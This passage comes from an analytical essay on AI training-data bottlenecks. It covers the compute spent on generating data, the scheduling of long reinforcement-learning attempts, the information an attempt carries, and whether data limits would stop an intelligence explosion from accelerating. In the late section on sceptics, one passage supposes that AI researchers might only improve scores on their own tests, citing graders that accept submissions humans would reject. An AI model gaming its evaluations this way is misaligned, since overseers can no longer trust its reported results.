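Generating three tokens for each one kept therefore takes as much computation as the training. The formula assumes that the same model generates the data and learns from it, and it leaves out the extra computation that long texts require.

Chips are also much less efficient at generating text than at training. They process all the tokens of a text together in training, but when generating, each token depends on the one before, so the chips must read the model's parameters from memory again at every step. *SortedRL* (2026) identifies this memory traffic as the main limit on generation speed. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that chips reach 15 to 35 per cent of their peak speed in pre-training. For reinforcement learning, which consists largely of generation, the main text gives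 5 to 20 per cent, but the appendix gives 1 to 10 per cent.

The last column of the table assumes 30 per cent for training and 10 per cent for generation.

| Tokens generated per token kept | Generation cost relative to training, in operations | Generation cost relative to training, in chip time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 16 | 5.3 | 16 |

The ratio of 16 comes from *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario. Dean guesses that OpenAI had to generate about 16 tokens with GPT-4o for each high-quality token it got after searching and grading. A company can reduce the computing power and time needed by generating data with a smaller model or by using the same data in several training runs.

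Reinforcement learning usually trains on failed attempts as well as successful ones, so it generates about as much data as it trains on. Generation would then be a quarter of the arithmetic, but it takes a much larger share of the time, which *psRL* (2026) measured at 53 to 72 per cent across four kinds of AI agent. Much of that time is wasted because chips that finish their own attempts early have to wait for the rest. According to *BubbleSpec* (2026), these chips can be idle for more than 60 per cent of the generation phase.

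Updating the model can take longer than generating the data. *psRL* split each attempt into many training examples, which made updating the model the bottleneck. For one industrial agent, total training time rose to between 1.78 and 2.5 times its earlier level.

### How companies divide their chips

The best public figures separate final training runs from everything else. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024, and another $1.8 billion on running models for customers. The $5 billion includes $3 billion for training and $2 billion for research. The research figure is partly an assumption. OpenAI was spreading that cost over several years, and news reports gave only the annual amount of $1 billion, so Epoch AI assumed the cost covered two years.

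Denain and Wu compare that estimate with figures from two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public.

| Company | Research and development computing | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest covers experiments, data generation and models that the companies never released, and outsiders can't tell how much went to each. The shares measure spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations than of the spending, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently. Denain and Wu count post-training as part of the final run, so the last column already includes any attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning.

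Transformer mentions guesses that data generation takes around 20 per cent of computing power. Dean published a guess of that size in April 2025, in a breakdown of a leading AI company's computing power.

| Use of chips | 2024 | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Generating data | 20% | 27% | 22% |
| Experiments | 4% | 14% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 6% | 6% |
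| Serving customers | 33% | 20% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 3% | 4% |

Dean calls this breakdown a best guess, not an informed forecast, and it fits poorly with Epoch AI's estimate. In Dean's 2024 column, training runs use 62 per cent of the chips that don't serve customers or monitor models, whereas Epoch AI estimates that final training runs account for about 10 per cent of research and development spending. Training runs for unreleased models could explain part of the gap. But if Dean overestimated the share for training, the share for data could be well above 20 per cent, or the share for experiments could be higher instead.

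Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's planned spending on computing power in 2026 at about $50 billion. A fifth of that would be about $10 billion.

### When data takes chips from experiments

The growth law that Forethought uses has no term for data generation, but it can show the cost of diverting chips. Computing power for experiments has an exponent of λ(1 − α), which is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 with the middle values. If a company moves a share d of its experiment chips to data generation, the pace of software progress is multiplied by

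(1 − d)^0.3

Moving half the chips used for experiments to generating data slows progress by 19 per cent, and moving 90 per cent of them halves the pace. In Dean's late-2027 column, data takes 22 per cent of the company's chips and experiments take 35 per cent. If the company could do without the data, using all of those chips for experiments would make progress about 16 per cent faster.

The exponent could be wrong, but the estimates of researchers interviewed for *AI 2027* imply a similar one, about 0.22. Forethought reports that the researchers expected to make progress 40 per cent more slowly with a tenth of the computing power. With that exponent, losing half the chips would slow progress by 14 per cent.

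Progress slows more if data generation also takes some of the chips that run the AI researchers. Halving the chips for both research labour and experiments slows progress by 34 per cent. Some sceptics believe that extra labour can't make up for lost experiments at all. If they are right, halving only the chips for experiments would slow progress by the same amount.

Diverting a constant share of computing power to generating data makes the whole explosion take proportionally longer, but it doesn't change r, so it can't turn acceleration into deceleration. If the share grows, progress can decelerate. For example, if each generation of AI needs four times as many generated tokens as the last, and better software halves the chip time per token, generating the data takes twice as many chips each generation.

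| Generation | Share of experiment chips moved to data | Pace compared with no diversion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 94% |
| 2 | 40% | 86% |
| 3 | 80% | 62% |
| 4 | 160% | impossible without taking longer |

More generally, let the chips left for experiments shrink in proportion to S^(−δ), where S is the level of software. The exponent in the growth law falls from p(1 − 1/r) to p(1 − 1/r) − 0.3δ. With p at 0.3, progress accelerates only if

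δ < 1 − 1/r

If r is 1.2, the number of chips left for experiments must halve less than once every six doublings of software. If r is 1.9, it can halve almost once every two doublings.

The share may not grow like this. If each doubling of software halved the computing power needed per token, a company could double its generated data each time without using more chips. But a doubling can also come from a more capable model that needs as much computing power per token as before. The new model may also need longer tasks to learn from, and each attempt at those takes more tokens.

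### Ten-hour attempts

Suppose a task takes an AI system ten hours. If the system thinks 30 times as fast as a human, as Forethought assumes for ASARA, this is equivalent to 300 hours of human thought. If training makes 1,000 updates and each must wait for new attempts by the latest model, training takes 10,000 hours, or about 417 days. More chips would let the model make more attempts at once, but each would still take ten hours.

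*Heddle* (2026) found that the slowest attempts by a coding agent took more than four times as long as the median. If the median attempt took ten hours and every update waited for a 40-hour attempt, training would last over four and a half years. A time limit prevents this but also cuts off attempts that might have succeeded.

Asynchronous training reduces the waiting. Some chips generate attempts continuously while others train on whichever attempts have finished, as *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes. By the time a long attempt ends, the model has already changed, so training has to learn from the behaviour of an older version. If attempts can be up to d updates out of date, the total time is roughly

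number of updates × length of an attempt / (d + 1)

With d at 4, the 417 days become 83.

In *QwenGyre*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, to build whole software projects from written specifications. The model made 16 attempts at each problem, and for 61 per cent of problems the longest attempt took at least four hours. The table compares three ways of scheduling the same number of chips.

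| Schedule | Time for 48 updates |
|---|---|
| Fixed groups of chips for generation and training | 134.6 hours |
| All chips alternate between generation and training | 91.5 hours |
| Chips move from generation to training as attempts finish | 75.4 hours |

The fixed split was the slowest method, even though it is asynchronous, because its training chips often had nothing to train on and couldn't help with generation. The flexible schedule took about 1.6 hours per update. At that rate, 1,000 updates would take 65 days.

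The formula above fits a smaller model in the same study fairly well. The longest attempt at each problem averaged 2.96 hours, and attempts were 1.5 updates out of date on average. With these values, the formula gives about 1.2 hours per update, compared with an actual figure of 1.3 hours over the first 12 updates.

A company can't simply keep raising d. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) observes that even moderately outdated attempts can make language model training stall or become unstable. As one compromise, the system in *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) pauses unfinished attempts at each update and continues them with the new model, then excludes from training any tokens whose probability under the current model is very different from when they were generated. Other systems, according to *DORA* (2026), start more attempts than they need and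 drop the slowest, which saves time but risks removing the tasks that most need long work. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) makes only one attempt per problem, so the model can learn from each attempt without waiting for others at the same problem.

Faster inference shortens each attempt but uses chips less efficiently. In Dean's example of a large model on 1,000 chips of a type expected in 2027, the chips can run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second each or 1,000 copies at 1,350. The faster setting would cut ten hours of pure text generation to 20 minutes, but generating the same total amount of data would take about 15 times as much chip time.

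For AI research, some of the ten hours would be spent running experiments, which faster text generation doesn't shorten. If experiments took five of those hours, the attempt would take at least five hours, however fast the model generated text.

Rewards for intermediate steps let the model learn before it finishes a task. If a company could score a ten-hour task every hour and update the model each time, 1,000 updates would take 42 days. But it would need a reliable test for each stage, and an hour of research often produces nothing that a test can score. Wang and colleagues use a more limited version, scoring whatever work the model has completed when an attempt runs out of time. They did not measure how much this helped.

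A company may also need far fewer than 1,000 updates. The Qwen model's success rate rose from 52.5 to 58.5 per cent in 48 updates. With ten-hour attempts and no overlap, that many updates would take 20 days.

### How much a model learns from one attempt

The number of updates and attempts depends on how much the model learns from each. A pass-or-fail reward can carry at most one bit of information, the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If the model passes with probability q, the reward carries

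H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) bits

*Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) calculates that an attempt provides one bit of information if half of the attempts pass, 0.81 bits if a quarter do, and 0.54 if one in eight does. At a pass rate of 1 per cent, it provides only 0.08 bits, so the hardest tasks provide the least information per attempt.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) compares this with pre-training, where each token provides about three bits of information even late in the process. A million tokens of text would therefore provide about three million bits, while a million-token attempt with a pass-or-fail reward provides at most one bit. For the attempt lengths the paper considers, reinforcement learning provides 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information than pre-training for the same amount of computation.

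The Qwen run is an extreme example of how many tokens a model can process for little information about success. Each of its 48 updates used 512 attempts, for a total of 24,576. At around 700,000 tokens per attempt, the model read or wrote about 17 billion tokens. If the rewards had been pass or fail, the attempts would have provided at most three kilobytes of information about success. The actual rewards gave credit for partial progress, so they could provide somewhat more.

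*One Policy Is Enough* (2026) trained models to choose the right software tools for chemistry tasks, either by imitating correct examples token by token or by reinforcement learning with a single score per attempt. Imitation did better on all three models tested, by 0.28, 1.43 and 8.96 points on a measure of correct tool use, which suggests that the limited feedback from a single score matters in practice.

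But counting bits makes reinforcement learning look worse than it is. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* points out that reinforcement learning can produce large gains within ten updates, which pre-training could never do. It argues that this is because most of the bits in pre-training concern details irrelevant to the task, while the reward concerns only success. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) similarly argues that the reward separates useful information from noise. The first article also notes that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts works less well than reinforcement learning. Imitation had an advantage in the chemistry study because there were correct examples to copy, which a company at the frontier may not have.

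A few bits of well-targeted information can improve a skill the model nearly has, but they can't teach it a new field. The article therefore predicts that companies will keep using dense training on text or demonstrations to bring a model to the point where some of its attempts succeed.

Researchers disagree about how much computation larger gains require. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* finds that reinforcement learning typically needs 10,000 times as much training computation to match the gain from letting a model use 100 times as much computation when answering. On fixed hardware, a 10,000-fold increase would require about 13 doublings of training efficiency. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data behind this comparison is limited and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly.

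A model can learn more from each attempt if a teacher model evaluates every token instead of only the final result. According to *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the number of tokens overstates the benefit, because many of them teach nearly the same thing and others reflect quirks of a single attempt. The method also needs a teacher that is better than the student at the task, and there may be no such teacher for a company's strongest model.

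## Whether AI can make data better than the best human data

Once a company's strongest model surpasses the company's researchers, it has no better AI or human to learn from, so any further improvement in its training data must come from AI. Tom Davidson of Forethought examined this problem in the September 2026 analysis of data bottlenecks and concluded that these bottlenecks would slow a software intelligence explosion but not stop it from accelerating.

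### Quantity, quality and coverage

Forethought separates three ways in which data can fall short:

- **Quantity.** The company needs more data of a kind it already has, such as more programming tasks of the same difficulty.
- **Quality.** The company needs data that teaches the same skills at a higher level, such as an expert's step-by-step solutions to hard mathematics problems.
- **Coverage.** The company needs data on skills that its dataset lacks. A collection of finished financial models, for example, doesn't show how an analyst builds one.

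Forethought doesn't expect the quantity of data to matter much inside the loop. Software progress reduces the amount of data needed for a given ability, and researchers can reuse the same data across experiments. On fixed hardware, a company couldn't keep multiplying its training data, because every extra token takes computation. A very fast explosion would probably require each training run to use less computation than the one before.

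This argument shows that the need for data would stop growing, but not that a company would have enough at the start. A balanced run of 10^29 operations, the size in Forethought's spreadsheet simulation, needs about 580 trillion tokens. The pool of web text that Mohri and colleagues considered has 240 trillion, so the model would have to train on it about 2.4 times. According to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), earlier experiments found that up to four passes over the same text are almost as good as new text, but the benefit fades quickly after that. The pool would therefore be large enough if most of it were worth training on. If only a tenth of it were, the run would need 24 passes.

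### The human-quality ceiling

The human-quality ceiling is roughly the quality of the best data a company can easily get from human experts or from things people have made. An expert's recorded demonstration of how to design an experiment is at the ceiling, and a good student's is below it. Forethought admits the concept is vague, because a company can improve on an expert's demonstration with a little processing, and it isn't clear how much processing still counts as easy.

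The argument starts from the premise that past gains in data quality drew on knowledge people already had. Filtering removes text far worse than the best human data, and rewriting produces more text close to that quality. Companies have since moved closer to that level. OpenAI reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models as demonstrations. Scale AI, which supplies training data, has shifted from crowdworkers to credentialed experts, and the start-up Mechanize turns real software into training environments. The premise fits most training data, but AlphaZero is an exception because it learned chess without human games.

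To make data better than the best human data, AI has to construct it, because there is no human knowledge to extract. It could think about a problem for much longer than usual and then train its successor to produce the better answer directly. Researchers call repeated rounds of this "iterated distillation and amplification", and AlphaZero used search in much the same way to improve its chess moves. AI would also have to design environments that teach it to write better software than any that exists. Unlike human experts, AI would need to think for unusually long to produce a useful demonstration, and the extra thinking uses scarce chips.

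The last premise is that construction is harder than extraction but still possible, because setting a difficult problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it. Human experts already build environments around problems they can't solve. A successful attempt at such a problem is better than any demonstration a person could have recorded. This argument is convincing for proofs and fast code, which are easy to check, but much less so for choosing a research direction.

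Forethought mentions a reason to think the ceiling set by the best human data matters little. In many areas, data quality has been approaching that ceiling for years, and progress may not have slowed there. But progress has been fastest in programming and mathematics, where work is easiest to check, so we can infer little from them about research judgement. Some kinds of expertise are already scarce. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds training environments for leading AI companies, told Transformer that only a few top specialists in attacking AI systems are available to help design environments that train models to resist such attacks.

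### The paradigm tax

The human-quality ceiling limits how good the data can be. The paradigm tax is the drop in AI's ability when it works with newly invented techniques, which no body of human writing covers.

Forethought starts the explosion at what it calls AI-human parity, when a company would progress as fast with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. Forethought guesses that the two together might supply ten times as much research labour, making software progress about three times as fast and overall AI progress about twice as fast. METR's estimate for Anthropic is also about a doubling, but it covers well-defined tasks and doesn't show that AI has reached parity.

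At parity, AI systems would be faster, more numerous and better read than human researchers, but they would probably still have poor sample efficiency, needing far more data than a person to learn a new skill. The essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, roughly 100,000 to a million times as many.

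The size of the gap depends on what one counts as training data. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* objects that a teenager who learns to drive in 30 hours has already spent nearly two decades learning about the world. The essay answers that even with those years included, human drivers need at least 1,000 times less data than Waymo's and Tesla's self-driving cars. Models also need a lot of new data for each additional skill, even after pre-training has given them a broad education.

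Larger models would close little of the gap. In the loss formula that Bergsma and colleagues fit, limited data accounts for about 53 per cent of the loss that scaling can remove, and limited model size accounts for the rest. An infinitely large model would remove the second part. The first part could then grow 1.9-fold without raising the total, which would allow the company to cut its data by a factor of

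1.9^(1/0.282) ≈ 10

The essay reaches the same figure with constants from another study.

AI can match humans at using today's methods, despite its poor sample efficiency, because people have written so much about them. Its training data includes millions of explanations, billions of lines of code and many environments that companies built over years. None of this covers what AI later invents. Forethought expects inventions at least as important as mixture-of-experts networks, which use only some of their parameters for each token, and probably some as important as the Transformer. AI might also create new programming languages and new ways to organise research. It could then be worse than humans at using its own inventions, even while matching them on older techniques.

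Forethought argues that adding a few AI-written descriptions of each invention to the next model's training data would not be enough to teach the model that invention. Today's models learned the Transformer from millions of tutorials, answers and programs that use it, rather than from the original paper. The first account of an idea is also seldom the best. For example, physicists understand general relativity better now than Einstein did in 1917. A company would have to generate a similarly large and varied body of text, and models often learn less from synthetic text than from human text.

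Producing enough training data still looks manageable, because AI can easily explain one technique in many different ways. AI systems can also run thousands of small experiments with a new technique and train on the results. Forethought expects that they will eventually learn new techniques better than people do. Thousands of copies of a model can practise a new method at once, when even the most experienced people have had only a short time to use it.

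Until then, a company could avoid any invention whose tax exceeded its benefit. This would also slow progress, because it would skip ideas it could otherwise have used.

### Why a constant handicap leaves r alone

Forethought's central claim is that the ceiling and the tax cause a one-time drop in the pace of progress. Without useful human data, each later improvement takes longer by about the same proportion.

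Forethought illustrates this with a hypothetical explosion. Without a data bottleneck, AI takes four months to go from human-level to somewhat superhuman, and one more month to reach superintelligence. With the bottleneck, the first step takes six months and the second takes one and a half. The total rises from 5 months to 7.5, but the second step still takes a quarter as long as the first.

In the growth law, this handicap divides the constant by 1.5:

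growth rate of S = (constant / 1.5) × S^(p − p/r)

Every step takes 1.5 times as long. The exponent and r stay the same, so a loop that would have accelerated still accelerates.

The conclusion follows, but the example describes a very fast explosion. The pace of progress must double twice for a step to take a quarter as long as the equally large step before it. If N is 5, each step must include 10 doublings of software. With the middle values of Forethought's August 2025 forecast, N is 20 and each step would need to include 40 doublings, more than the forecast allows before software reaches its limits.

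A slower loop would take much longer to recover from the same slowdown. After slowing by a factor of 1.5, it needs about 0.58 × N doublings to regain its earlier pace, which is three if N is 5 and 12 if N is 20. In the August forecast, r falls below 1 after only about six doublings. Without the slowdown, the pace in that forecast peaks about 12 per cent above its starting level. If the slowdown applies from the start, the peak is 25 per cent below that level, so progress would accelerate, as Forethought says, but would never regain its original pace.

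The paradigm tax might be temporary. Forethought describes it in one place as applying to every new paradigm, but says elsewhere that it ends once AI can learn new ideas without a large body of human writing. In that case, the constant in the growth law would fall early in the explosion and later recover, which would make progress accelerate more sharply for a time.

### A handicap that grows

Replacing human data could become harder with each step, although Forethought is right that the loss of that data doesn't itself affect a later step more than an earlier one. Better models need harder problems, which can take longer to attempt and more work to check. Human experts can help design the first tasks above the ceiling but may understand less and less of the later ones. New techniques also build on each other, so human writing would cover a shrinking part of what an AI researcher has to know.

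Suppose that every doubling of software makes the handicap 2^γ times as large. The growth law becomes

growth rate of S = constant × S^(p − p/r − γ)

This has the same effect as lowering r to a new value, r′, where

1/r′ = 1/r + γ/p

Progress accelerates only if γ is less than p(1 − 1/r). The table gives this limit as a percentage for four pairs of p and r values from the models discussed earlier.

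| r | p | Fastest growth in the handicap that still allows acceleration, per doubling of software | r′ if the handicap grows by 5% per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.3 | 3.5% | 0.94 |
| 1.39 | 1.4 | 31% | 1.30 |
| 1.9 | 0.3 | 10% | 1.31 |
| 3.6 | 0.6 | 35% | 2.53 |

In Forethought's example, the handicap would have to quadruple from the first step to the second to stop progress from accelerating. With the middle values of the August forecast, it would have to grow by only 3.5 per cent per doubling. So the claim that data can't prevent acceleration is fairly safe if the loop is strong, but it needs much better evidence if r is close to 1.

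Even a one-time handicap can stop progress from accelerating for a while if it arrives gradually. A 50 per cent handicap that builds up evenly over ten doublings adds about 4.1 per cent with each doubling. With r at 1.2 and p at 0.3, progress would not accelerate during those ten doublings.

In a footnote, Forethought describes a case in which the effect reverses. If data becomes steadily harder to improve as it approaches the human-quality ceiling, past progress already includes a small slowdown every year. These slowdowns end once AI passes the ceiling, so estimates of r from past progress are too low for the period that follows. If the slowdowns had amounted to 3.5 per cent per doubling, an estimate of 1.2 would imply an r of 1.5 above the ceiling.

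The change from extracting existing knowledge to constructing new knowledge could be gradual, because a company doesn't have to finish one before starting the other. It could begin constructing data in each field as soon as that became cheaper than hiring better experts, which would spread the change over many years. AI companies already construct data in mathematics and programming. Forethought prefers the version with a sudden change, because the two activities seem different. A gradual change makes the reversal more plausible than Forethought allows, provided that constructing data doesn't itself become steadily harder.

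### What evidence would separate the two

A company could distinguish a constant handicap from a growing one by recording how much chip time and expert labour it uses on data for each equal gain in research ability. If the handicap is constant, this amount jumps when the model passes the best human data and then follows its earlier trend, whereas if the handicap is growing, the amount keeps rising faster than before. The company would need records from later steps because both kinds of handicap begin with a slowdown.

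Such measurements would have to cover a long period. With r at 1.2, the handicap that just prevents acceleration reaches only 41 per cent after ten doublings, and ordinary variation between projects could hide a handicap of that size. Fields where AI has already passed human experts, such as board games, offer longer records, but their results are unusually easy to check.

Researchers could study the paradigm tax before an explosion by removing a technique from a model's training data. They could then give the model a short description of the technique, and later a large body of AI-written text about it, and measure how much research ability each restores. Removing a series of techniques that build on each other would show whether the tax grows with each one. Researchers could also extend Ho and Whitfill's proposed data experiments to successive generations of self-generated data to see whether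 each generation contributes less than the last.

### How much data can better training save?

If models learned more from each example, a company would need to construct less data, and the paradigm tax would shrink. Recent experiments have trained models with considerably less data, mostly at a small scale and by using more computation.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) estimates how well a model could perform with a fixed amount of text and unlimited computing power. Its best recipe uses repeated passes over the text, larger models, strong regularisation (penalties that discourage memorising) and an ensemble (separately trained models with combined predictions). With 200 million tokens, the recipe's estimated best performance matched that of an ordinary method using 5.17 times as much data. Distilling an ensemble into a single model one-eighth the size kept 83 per cent of the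 ensemble's benefit.

*q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) went further with 100 million tokens, about half of what a person takes in by adulthood on the essay's estimate. The method repeatedly raises and lowers the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the model, and saves a copy at the end of each cycle. Each new copy learns partly from the previous copy's predictions. The method then uses a small set of unused text to set how much weight each copy gets in the combined prediction.

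| Method | Amount of text | Data saving compared with a standard method |
|---|---|---|
| Eight separate models, 256 passes in total | 100 million tokens | 10-fold |
| q0, 256 passes in total | 100 million tokens | 12-fold |
| q0, 960 passes in total | 100 million tokens | 12.9-fold |
| Canon layers | 1 trillion tokens | 1.4-fold |

The last q0 result took 960 passes, or 96 billion tokens of training, to match a standard model trained on 1.29 billion tokens. That is about 75 times as much training, and almost four times as many passes as the previous row for very little extra benefit. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (Yang, Miao and Bordelon, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect such diminishing returns. With fixed data and model size, more computation brings the loss closer to a limit but can't take it below.

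Canon layers are a small addition to the Transformer that mixes information from neighbouring tokens. *Physics of Language Models* reports that an 8-billion-parameter model with these layers matched the ordinary model's best score on a broad knowledge test after training on about 30 per cent less text. This saving is much smaller, but it comes from a far larger experiment and doesn't require many passes over the data. Savings often shrink in careful tests. Some new training algorithms were reported to cut training by 29 to 50 per cent, but a later comparison with well-tuned older methods found a saving of at most 9 per cent.

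Using more computation to make up for limited data is a poor choice for an entire pre-training run on fixed hardware, but it could work well for a new technique described in only a small body of text. Training a model with 0.9 trillion parameters on 100 million tokens 960 times would take about 5 × 10^23 operations, or 0.5 per cent of a run of 10^26. Even if q0's extra steps tripled that computation, a company could do this for dozens of techniques. This assumes that the data savings carry over from q0's 1.8-billion-parameter model to a much larger one that has already finished pre-training. *Pre-training under infinite compute* offers some support, since its methods made further training on mathematical text 17.5 times as data-efficient.

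AI has also begun to do research on data efficiency. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Qiushi Engine, an AI research system, entered a competition for models trained on a dataset of at most 10 million words, with at most 100 million words processed during training, counting repeats. The system reviewed the literature, ran experiments and used its findings to improve its first model. Its two models scored 42.02 and 42.25, ahead of the best outside entry at 41.80.

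The second model's lead is small, and about two-thirds of it comes from two tests of how closely a model's behaviour resembles human reading and word learning. Another entry did better on the seven language tasks alone. The result shows that AI can carry out a long research programme on sample efficiency, but it is far from the breakthrough needed to close a gap of 100,000-fold or more.

### Does the loop need better learners first?

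A reader of Forethought's article suggested that an explosion might be difficult or impossible before AI reaches roughly human sample efficiency. Research taste goes out of date as a field advances, so a researcher must keep updating it from a few recent results. An AI that learns poorly from few examples would fall behind the field it was advancing. *You can't skip exploration* makes the related point that even a superhumanly fast reasoner with the world's combined knowledge would have to run experiments to make discoveries, and taste helps decide which experiments are worth running.

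Forethought's article anticipates part of this objection. At parity, humans would continue to do the work for which little data exists. Without them, AI would have to rely on constant testing and very long periods of thought. This would slow progress considerably, but AI's speed and numbers could make up for it.

Whether they could depends on how much compute each experiment takes. Suppose a person can learn to judge a new technique from 100 small experiments and an AI needs 10,000 times as many. If each experiment takes 40 hours on one chip, a company with 100,000 chips could run all million in about 17 days. If the technique matters only at large scale, the company couldn't run even 100 experiments. The objection is therefore strongest for techniques that matter only at large scale, which are also the hardest to verify.

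If the reader is right, the explosion would start later, but the paradigm tax would mostly disappear, because Forethought expects the tax to end once AI learns about as efficiently as people do.

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy organisation GovAI, doubts that automated researchers would find the new learning methods at all. Reed told Transformer that even very good automated researchers will probably be weaker at inventing new paradigms. Much of what they need to learn exists only in people's heads or depends on studies that nobody has done, and better sample efficiency can't help them learn a skill from data that doesn't exist. Reed expects many small delays to add up to several years.

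Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, adds that the record of pure algorithmic gains in sample efficiency looks weak, since better data seems to explain much of past progress. Reed also doubts that AI researchers in a data centre could tell which of two learning algorithms is better without a varied set of real problems. Without such a set, they might only improve scores on their own tests. On one well-known programming benchmark, human maintainers would reject almost half of the submissions that automatic graders accept.

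The worry about real problems is weaker inside the loop than outside it, because an AI company's own research constantly supplies them. The doubt about paradigms is harder to answer. In Epoch AI's test, leading models could not match a recent human-invented training method they had not seen, and Qiushi Engine's gains were incremental. Davidson's reasons for optimism are that human learning proves much better sample efficiency is possible and that an explosion would allow a massive search for it. But we can't infer from human learning how long that search would take. If AI found no new paradigms, it would face little paradigm tax, but it would have to rely on a shrinking supply of improvements to existing methods, which would lower r.

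Forethought would be surprised if the ceiling and the tax together made the explosion more than twice as long, though this is a judgement rather than a model result. Its simulation of retraining with a 100-day first run gave a larger, threefold delay. The judgement depends on the handicap staying roughly constant. If r is near 1.2 and the handicap grows by even a few per cent with each doubling, progress would not accelerate, so there would be no explosion.

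## Real-world data for work outside AI research

An AI that had become very good at AI research might still know little about most other jobs. Some sceptics conclude that an AI company's feedback loop would stall, or never start, without data from the wider world. Others think the loop might run, but that the resulting AI would need years to learn work outside the company. Such a delay is compatible with any value of r for the company's feedback loop.

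Forethought divides the future into three phases. AI companies first scale up their models until AI matches humans at AI research, then a software intelligence explosion follows, and finally AI spreads through the economy. Davidson thinks a lack of data could significantly delay the first phase, and guesses that in the last phase AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion.

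### What the sceptics argue

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt the loop itself. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), they argue that research needs data as well as thought, and that more of one may not make up for a shortage of the other. They know of no good estimate of how well it does so in AI research, so they give manufacturing as an example. The elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American factories is about 0.7. If labour and experiments had that elasticity and equal weight, even unlimited labour could raise the total research input only about fivefold:

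2^(0.7/(1 − 0.7)) ≈ 5

Erdil and Barnett conclude that at this elasticity the explosion would end before software became ten times as efficient. They concede that AI research might be unusual in having an elasticity of 1 or more, which would remove the limit.

The data in this argument come from experiments that a company runs on its own chips. Filming people at work would not provide more of this data. The outside world matters only because a company that needs more chips depends on chip factories and their suppliers.

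Erdil and Barnett also expect broad automation to come before the automation of research. They list 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judge that only six of these, including just one of the five most important, require abstract reasoning alone. An AI that could do all 14 could probably do most ordinary jobs too. This is a good argument about science in general, but it applies much less to AI research, because AI researchers don't handle toxic materials or prepare tissue samples.

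Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, are mainly concerned with the delay outside AI research. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they write that their case for slow effects would hold even if progress in AI methods could be sped up without limit. Much of what an organisation knows is not written down, so AI has to learn it through use, sector by sector and sometimes one organisation at a time. In the statement *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan say they take self-improving AI seriously and expect capabilities to keep rising quickly, but still expect the speed of human and organisational change to determine how fast society is transformed.

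The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's objection applies both inside and outside the company. He suspects that AI will need "mind-stretching amounts of human expert trajectories" in every field, as Transformer reports. In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) notes that the companies are building skills into their models one by one, which would make little sense if they were close to an AI that learned as people do. But a company also needs products to sell in the meantime, so this is weak evidence of what it expects in the long run.

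Some of this material is cheap. More than 35 companies sell training environments, according to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, and a working copy of a website often costs about $20,000. OpenAI has bought hundreds, which at that price comes to several million dollars. Expert time is harder to buy. Reed cites Mechanize, which says one of its engineers spends a week building an environment to fix a single failure in a leading model. At that rate, fixing 10,000 failures would take about 200 engineer-years, which a rich company could afford if there were enough engineers. Peter McIntyre complains that some specialties don't have enough, and that rushing the work produces "slop".

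Erdil and Barnett co-founded Mechanize. In its founding statement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *You Better Mechanize*, the company promises simulated workplaces that cover everything people do in their jobs, including long tasks with no clear criteria for success. So Erdil and Barnett evidently believe that simulation can teach ordinary work. Reed disagrees, arguing that for most jobs the internet holds descriptions and advice but no record of anyone doing the work, so training on it would be like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games.

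Reed gave Transformer the example of chip-making to show how unwritten knowledge would slow AI research. Even if every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC wore a camera, narrated the job and answered the AI's questions, Reed suspects that the company would need months of recordings to begin with, that the first attempt would fail, and that learning to use this new kind of data would take longer still. But a software intelligence explosion doesn't require new chips, so this example is evidence only of a delay outside the software feedback loop.

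A lack of data about research skills could delay the full automation of AI research. Data about law or farming would affect the feedback loop only if AI needed it to invent or test better learning methods.

### Does a learning algorithm transfer?

Davidson's reply to the sceptics has four steps:

1. A trained network transfers poorly. One that has learned chess can't play Go.
2. A learning algorithm transfers well. The method that produced the chess network can produce a Go network too.
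3. An explosion inside a data centre would therefore need to produce an efficient learning algorithm, rather than a network that already knows every job.
4. That algorithm could then learn each job from about as much data as a person needs, and the data could be as messy as the experience people learn from.

The second step rests on three analogies, and they support the fourth step to very different degrees.

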